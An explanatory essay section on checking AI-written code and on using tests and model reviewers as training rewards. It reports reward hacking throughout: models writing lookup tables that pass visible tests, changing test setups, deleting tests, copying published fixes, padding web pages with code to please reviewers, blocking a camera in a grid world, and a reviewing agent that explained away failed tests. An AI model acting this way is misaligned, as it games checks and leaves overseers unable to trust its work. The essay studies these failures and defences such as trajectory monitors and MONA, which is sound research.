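Suppose 300 of 1,000 programs are wrong. The tests miss 20% of the wrong programs and reject 5% of the correct ones, while the reviewer misses 40% and rejects 10%. If their misses were independent, 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% of the wrong programs, or 24, would get past both.

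But some errors are harder to find than others. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, allow each fault i its own chance a(i) of escaping one check and b(i) of escaping the other. The chance that a randomly chosen fault escapes both is the average of a(i) × b(i), which equals

average of a × average of b + covariance of a and b.

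The covariance is positive if faults that are hard for one check tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. In the example, suppose the tests miss 5% of one half of the wrong programs and 35% of the other half, which averages 20%. The reviewer misses 15% of one half and 65% of the other, which averages 40%. If the same half is hard for both, they jointly miss

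(0.05 × 0.15 + 0.35 × 0.65) / 2 = 11.75%,

or about 35 programs. If each check is weak where the other is strong, the figure is

(0.05 × 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.15) / 2 = 4.25%,

or about 13 programs.

| Rule for accepting a program | Wrong programs accepted, of 300 | Correct programs rejected, of 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 60 | 35 |
| Reviewer only | 120 | 70 |
| Both, same programs hard for each | 35 | 70 to 105 |
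| Both, unrelated misses | 24 | 70 to 105 |
| Both, each strong where the other is weak | 13 | 70 to 105 |

The last column reaches 105 if the two checks reject different correct programs, so that their false failures add up. It falls to 70 only if the reviewer also rejects every correct program that the tests reject. Adding the reviewer to the tests therefore stops between 25 and 47 more wrong programs, but also rejects 35 to 70 more correct ones. That is worthwhile for a password check, where one error can be a disaster, but not for a script that somebody will run once. In the worst case, the reviewer misses everything that the tests miss, and requiring both stops no additional wrong programs.

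The same reasoning explains why a second run of the same reviewer helps less than a different check. Littlewood and colleagues prove that repeating a method never does better than the unrelated case, and does worse whenever some faults are harder for it than others. Two independent runs of the reviewer above would both miss

(0.15² + 0.65²) / 2 = 22.25%

of the wrong programs, or about 67. One run of the reviewer together with the tests leaves at most 35, even when the same programs are hard for both.

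Real checks could fall anywhere in this range. The Claude 5.5 reviewers accepted 59% of the wrong Django changes that the tests had missed, about the same share as in the least favourable of the three combined rows (35 of 60). But Shen and colleagues gave them no wrong changes that the original tests had caught, so we can't tell whether the reviewers were especially likely to miss the same errors as the tests or would have accepted a similar share of the other wrong changes too.

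When tests and a reviewer disagree about a program, investigating can be more useful than automatically rejecting it. *CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds coding tasks from existing software and has a coding agent attempt each task four times. A reviewing agent then reads the solutions alongside the task description, the tests and the original code. If a solution looks wrong but passes, or looks right but fails, the reviewer checks whether the tests match the description, and the researchers discard tasks with faulty tests. The reviewer's false alarms therefore remove some usable tasks, but they don't make a correct program fail.

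## What happens when models are trained against tests or reviews

The Claude 5.5 reviewers in the Django study judged 90 changes that already existed. A model in training keeps writing new programs, and the tests or reviews used to reward it influence which programs it writes next. An incorrect program that they accept earns the full reward, so training makes programs like it more common. A check that does well on a fixed set of programs can therefore fail as a reward.

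### How a rare false pass spreads

Suppose a model is working on hard tasks, and one in 1,000 of its programs is a lookup table like B, which always passes the visible tests. The rest are honest attempts, and 30% of them pass. About one in 300 passing programs is then a lookup table. Someone who read 100 passing programs would have a 72% chance of finding no lookup tables, and would then probably conclude that the tests were reliable.

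Now suppose the developers train the model on the programs that passed, so that its next batch has the same mix as those. Each round multiplies the ratio of lookup tables to honest attempts by β/α, where β is the chance that a lookup table passes and α is the chance that an honest attempt does. After k rounds,

ratio = (1 / 999) × (β / α)^k.

With β = 1 and α = 0.3, lookup tables make up 58% of the model's programs after six rounds and 94% after eight.

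This calculation is simplified, because honest attempts also improve with training. If 80% of honest attempts passed, lookup tables would need 31 rounds to reach half. A weak check therefore does damage fastest on tasks the model finds hard. The same calculation applies to code review if β is the chance that a reviewer approves a wrong program that contains, say, a reassuring comment. Large training runs also make rare tricks easy to find. A trick that appears in one of every 1,000 attempts would turn up about 25 times among the 25,000 attempts in one of Xiaomi's training steps.

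### What a reward needs

The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* uses three criteria for a check that serves as a reward:

- **Scalability:** whether the check can produce verdicts cheaply enough for training.
- **Faithfulness:** how much of what the user really wanted the verdicts reflect.
- **Robustness:** whether the verdicts stay accurate on varied and adversarial programs, and as the model in training gets better at exploiting the check.

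In these terms, tests fall short on faithfulness, model reviewers on robustness, and human experts on scalability. These ratings are the team's judgement, not measurements. Rating model reviewers as faithful is generous, given how many wrong Django changes they accepted. Model reviewers can consider aspects of a program that no test covers, but they often reach the wrong verdict.

The Qwen Team concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as models improve, so developers have to keep improving the check along with the model.

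### Better tasks and a record of the work

One improvement was to remove bad tasks. The team built an agent that explores a project and judges whether the task description is clear and whether the tests match it. The agent judged clarity more reliably than it judged the match with the tests. Tasks that a model never solved were much more likely to be bad, so some tasks that look difficult are actually broken. Training on the filtered tasks gave better results on two variants of SWE-bench and about the same results on SWE-bench Verified.

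A sound task can still have a shortcut. The Qwen Team had already deleted later changes from the projects' histories, because these could reveal the repair, and had cut off network access where the task didn't need it. It then ran an automated review of the trajectories for seven suspicious behaviours. These are four of them:

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | – | 60.0% |
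| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Changing the test setup | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Searching the project's history for the repair | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Retrieving an existing solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |

Attempts that retrieved an existing solution passed more often than average. So did those that searched outside sources for information about the repair, though only slightly. The other five behaviours were associated with lower pass rates. They could still sometimes help, since an agent may resort to them mainly on tasks that it would otherwise fail.

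A copied repair, like the one in Xiaomi's pytest case, passes both tests and source review because the final code is right. Someone who only wants the bug fixed may be happy with it. But training on it does harm by making the model more likely to look for a published repair next time. That habit is useless for a new bug in private software, which has no published repair. Even checking the code against a complete specification of the program wouldn't reveal the copying, because the copied code satisfies the specification.

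The team therefore added a monitor that reads each trajectory, including the commands, network accesses and edits. If part of the trajectory matches a known type of shortcut, the monitor lowers the reward for that part. Periodically during training, another agent searches recent trajectories for new shortcuts, and recurring ones go on the monitor's list of known types.

The Qwen Team then compared a model trained with the monitor and one trained without it. The figures are averages over three variants of SWE-bench, and the total is the sum of the first two rows.

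| Share of attempts | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a flagged shortcut ("clean") | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut ("hacked") | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The model trained without the monitor passed the tests more often. Anyone who looked only at test results would have chosen it, although more than 40% of its successes involved a flagged shortcut. Its successes without a flagged shortcut fell sharply late in training, while its test results could still rise.

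Some of the 20-point gain in clean successes may not reflect greater ability. A flagged success counts as a failure even if the model could have repaired the bug unaided. The monitor also determines which successes count as clean, so a shortcut it fails to flag would improve the score. In its summary, the team credits the task filter and the monitor together for these results, but the comparison is between training with and without the monitor.

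Still, this is good evidence that trajectories contain information that a reward needs and that the final code lacks.

### When longer code earns more

A reward based on reading the source code can also go wrong. The Qwen Team trained models to build web pages, which can run without errors and still look bad or have buttons that do nothing. The team's static reviewer read the source, looked at screenshots and scored each page against a checklist of about 26 items.

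On a fixed set of pages, this reviewer ranked eight models in nearly the same order as people did, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.91, but it agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons between pages. Errors on individual pages can average out when a reviewer ranks whole models over hundreds of tasks. They matter more in training, which rewards one attempt over another at the same task.

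When the team used static reviewers as the reward, models learned to raise their scores by writing longer and longer styling code and scripts, probably because code for an animation or a form looks like a feature whether or not it works.

The team's alternative judges the page in use:

1. A model reads the task and information about the page, and plans a list of actions such as clicking, scrolling and filling in a form.
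2. A program carries out these actions in a real browser and records what happens.
3. A model reviewer scores the page from images of the recording, the source and the checklist.

Models trained with this reward did better on test tasks, and the length of their code stayed stable. The comparison shows that a reviewer is harder to fool with extra code when it can also see what the code does. It doesn't show that reviewers shouldn't read source code, since this one still does.

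The Qwen Team had similar trouble with an agent that reviewed whole projects. At first the agent often read the code without running it, and gave good marks to code that was plausible but wrong. It sometimes repaired the code before grading it, or explained away failed tests. With better instructions, it picked the best of up to four projects 67% of the time, up from 58%, but a still more detailed version of the instructions lowered this to 60%.

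The best version of the reviewer was moderately useful for choosing training examples. A model trained on about 9,000 examples that the reviewer approved scored 23.5 on a benchmark of whole projects, compared with 21.6 for a model trained on the same number of random examples. Training on all 19,000 examples without review scored slightly higher than either, at 24.8.

A model reviewer's scores can also work well as a reward. Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Rollout Ends*, trained a small model by having a reviewer score unfinished attempts against a checklist for each task. The trained model solved 51.6% of the test problems, compared with 49.7% after ordinary training on test results. The two rewards agreed on only about 60% to 65% of pairs of attempts, even though the final scores were similar. A stronger model had written the checklists by comparing earlier attempts that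 passed the tests with ones that failed, so the reviewer still depended indirectly on tests.

### Judging a step before its consequences

The monitor can penalise only shortcuts that someone or something has recognised. Uesato and colleagues had described this weakness when discussing tampering, in which a system corrupts its own feedback to get a better score. Developers who penalise the tampering they find will catch the most noticeable cases, but may leave the subtle ones and the underlying cause in place.

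Uesato and colleagues give the example of an assistant trained to maximise users' overall satisfaction. It might influence users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy, and nobody may be able to measure this influence. They argue that feedback on individual actions removes the incentive to influence users in this way. The assistant could still change what users want, but the change wouldn't raise the reward for the action that caused it.

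A coding agent can tamper more simply by deleting the test for 2100 and then submitting C. If the reward depends only on whether the remaining tests pass, training rewards the deletion along with C. If a reviewer judges the deletion by itself, the later pass doesn't increase its reward. The reviewer will mark the deletion down if they notice it. If they miss it, they will give it the same reward as any other harmless-looking edit, so training doesn't specifically favour it.

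Grading each step is not enough for this argument to work. In the test-writing experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, the model had to write ten tests, which were graded separately from its program, and their grade counted a tenth as much as the program's. Ordinary reinforcement learning still taught the model to write easy tests.

Suppose both thorough and easy tests get full marks for correctness, but the program passes six of the ten thorough tests and all ten easy ones. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the tests get credit for everything that follows:

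- thorough tests: 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7
- easy tests: 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1

Under MONA, the method that Farquhar and colleagues propose, the reward for writing the tests is 0.1 either way. The general difference is in what each action tries to maximise:

- ordinary reinforcement learning: reward now + expected later rewards
- MONA: reward now + the overseer's approval

Approval here means the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be, made without seeing how it turned out.

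The experiment was small, with two steps and ten training runs for each method. It was also somewhat artificial, because the researchers told the model to act as a "bad programmer" so that training would have something to improve.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested direct tampering in a simple grid world. An agent had to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the task when it detected the box going in. The agent could collect the reward twice by pushing a box in front of the camera and then putting both boxes in the hole. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera, but an agent that considered only its next action and the approval for it did not.

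The researchers prove that their method removes the incentive to influence later rewards but leaves an incentive to influence whoever approves the current step. A model could still learn to write a convincing reason for deleting a test. If a single step is writing a whole program, approving it amounts to ordinary code review, with the same risk that the code only looks right. The researchers advise making each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately.

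### What the overseer has to know

In *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, Steven Byrnes examines Holden Karnofsky's earlier version of the same idea. In this version, an AI thinks in isolation for a while and proposes a step. People audit some of the proposals before anyone carries them out, and training adjusts only the thinking that led to the audited proposals. Training does not use the real consequences of a step.

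Byrnes at first thought that calling this process-based was "almost a shell game", because each proposal is the outcome of thinking that nobody inspects. Source code is also the outcome of uninspected thinking. Byrnes accepts that the method trains an AI to propose steps that look better to people than they are. Careful audits would limit this, and Byrnes considers the problem much less dangerous than rewarding harmful actions because they brought good results.

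Byrnes is more worried about how hard it would be to judge the AI's steps. An AI designing an airplane might propose asking a supplier at what temperature it tempers its bolts. An auditor who hasn't followed the project can't tell whether this is an excellent question or one of a thousand similar questions that would achieve nothing. Unless the auditor can recognise the useful question, the AI has no reason to prefer it. In the worst case, the auditor would have to redo much of the project to judge one step.

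When a coding agent proposes renaming a database column three hours into a task, a reviewer will find the proposal hard to judge. Steps that gather information are especially hard to judge, because the agent may run a test to settle a doubt that the reviewer can't see.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that judging steps one at a time would not reduce performance if the overseer could forecast each step's value perfectly. They also found that an agent in the grid world could learn the task from fairly inaccurate forecasts if it was allowed to plan a few steps ahead. They agree that judging single steps usually reduces performance, but how much it would do so in programming is an open question. Byrnes warns that this pessimism assumes a kind of AI that may differ from language models.

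### Reviewing at scale

All these methods need someone to judge the steps or the code, and models now write code faster than people can read it. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that weekly proposed changes to its code had more than doubled since the last quarter of 2025, and that review can quickly become the bottleneck. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that code output per engineer tripled in a year, and that many changes get only a skim. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes a product of about a million lines that agents wrote, and calls human time and attention the team's "one truly scarce resource". At ten lines a minute, one person would need about ten months of full-time work to read a million lines once.

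Both companies use model reviewers to make up the difference. When Anthropic introduced its reviewer, the share of changes that got substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. A person still decides whether to accept each change. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic launches a new code review tool to check AI-generated content*, the reviewer found something in 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines, with 7.5 findings on average, and in 31% of changes under 50 lines. InfoQ (2026) reports that engineers marked fewer than 1% of its findings as incorrect. That suggests few false alarms, although engineers may ignore a bad finding without marking it. The figure doesn't measure how many errors the reviewer missed.

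Each review costs $15 to $25 on average, according to Anthropic's *Set up Code Review for Claude Code*. That is cheap compared with an hour of an engineer's time, but very expensive as a training reward. At $20 each, reviews of all 25,000 attempts in one training step would cost $500,000. The short reviews by Opus in the Django study, at about 9 cents each, would cost $2,250, but they missed many of the wrong changes.

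OpenAI's account of its own reviewer explains why a company might want different reviewers for training and for daily work. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, want a comment to be worth the reader's time. If P is the probability that a finding is correct, the value of reporting it is

P × saving − cost of checking − (1 − P) × cost of a false alarm.

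Suppose an uncaught bug would waste an hour, checking a review comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm does as much harm as losing another 15 minutes, through distraction and lost trust. The comment is then worth making if it has more than about a 27% chance of being right. A comment that would save only 2 minutes isn't worth making even if it is certainly right, because checking it takes longer than that.

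In training, no engineer has to read the comments, so false alarms matter less and the reviewer should catch as many errors as possible. It can also use extra information about the task that an ordinary reviewer lacks. Trębacz and colleagues warn against using one reviewer for both training and ordinary review, because a model that learns to satisfy the training reviewer may write overcautious or stylised code.

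OpenAI's code reviewer gave better results when it could explore the whole project and run code than when it saw only the change. By October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 changes a day from outside OpenAI and every change inside it. The reviewer commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by OpenAI's agent Codex, and 46% of those comments led to a change in the code, compared with 53% of its comments on code written by people.

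The reviewer also found a large share of known serious bugs with a fraction of the computation used to write the code. This supports the view that checking code can take less computation than writing it. But when the researchers cut the reviewer's computation, its performance fell faster on code written by models than on code written by people. An earlier model reviewer had found the known bugs and people had confirmed them, so the test couldn't reveal errors that model reviewers generally miss.

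That matters because the same underlying model writes and reviews OpenAI's code. Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that the model is learning to get around its own reviews, but have no clean way to measure this. They compare how often the reviewer finds real problems in code by Codex and in code by people, and so far the reviewer has been about as effective on both. They also worry that teams will treat a review without comments as proof that the code is safe. In a talk on the same work, Trębacz argued that people's ability to verify code has to grow as fast as AI's ability to produce it.

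People can also give feedback on code without reading it. The Qwen Team collected more than 500,000 exchanges between engineers at its company and a coding assistant, and had a model judge from each reply whether the engineer was satisfied. Excluding opening requests, 20.0% of the replies were negative and 3.5% were positive. A model trained with these judgements to avoid disliked responses solved 59.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% for one trained only to imitate the conversations. But users mostly react to the problems they run into, so a user of C would have no complaint about its answers for recent years.

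The original argument for reading source code was that a person who understands a program can trust it on untested inputs. When a model does the reading, the person has to trust the model instead, and needs evidence of how often it is right. People can get some of this evidence by reading a random sample of the programs that the checks accepted. In the example at the start of this section, where one passing program in 300 was a lookup table, a sample of about 900 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. Reading the sample at ten minutes per program would take 150 hours, while reading all the programs in one of Xiaomi's training steps would take more than 4,000. The sample would soon be out of date, though, because the share of lookup tables among passing programs would rise to 11% after three more rounds of training.
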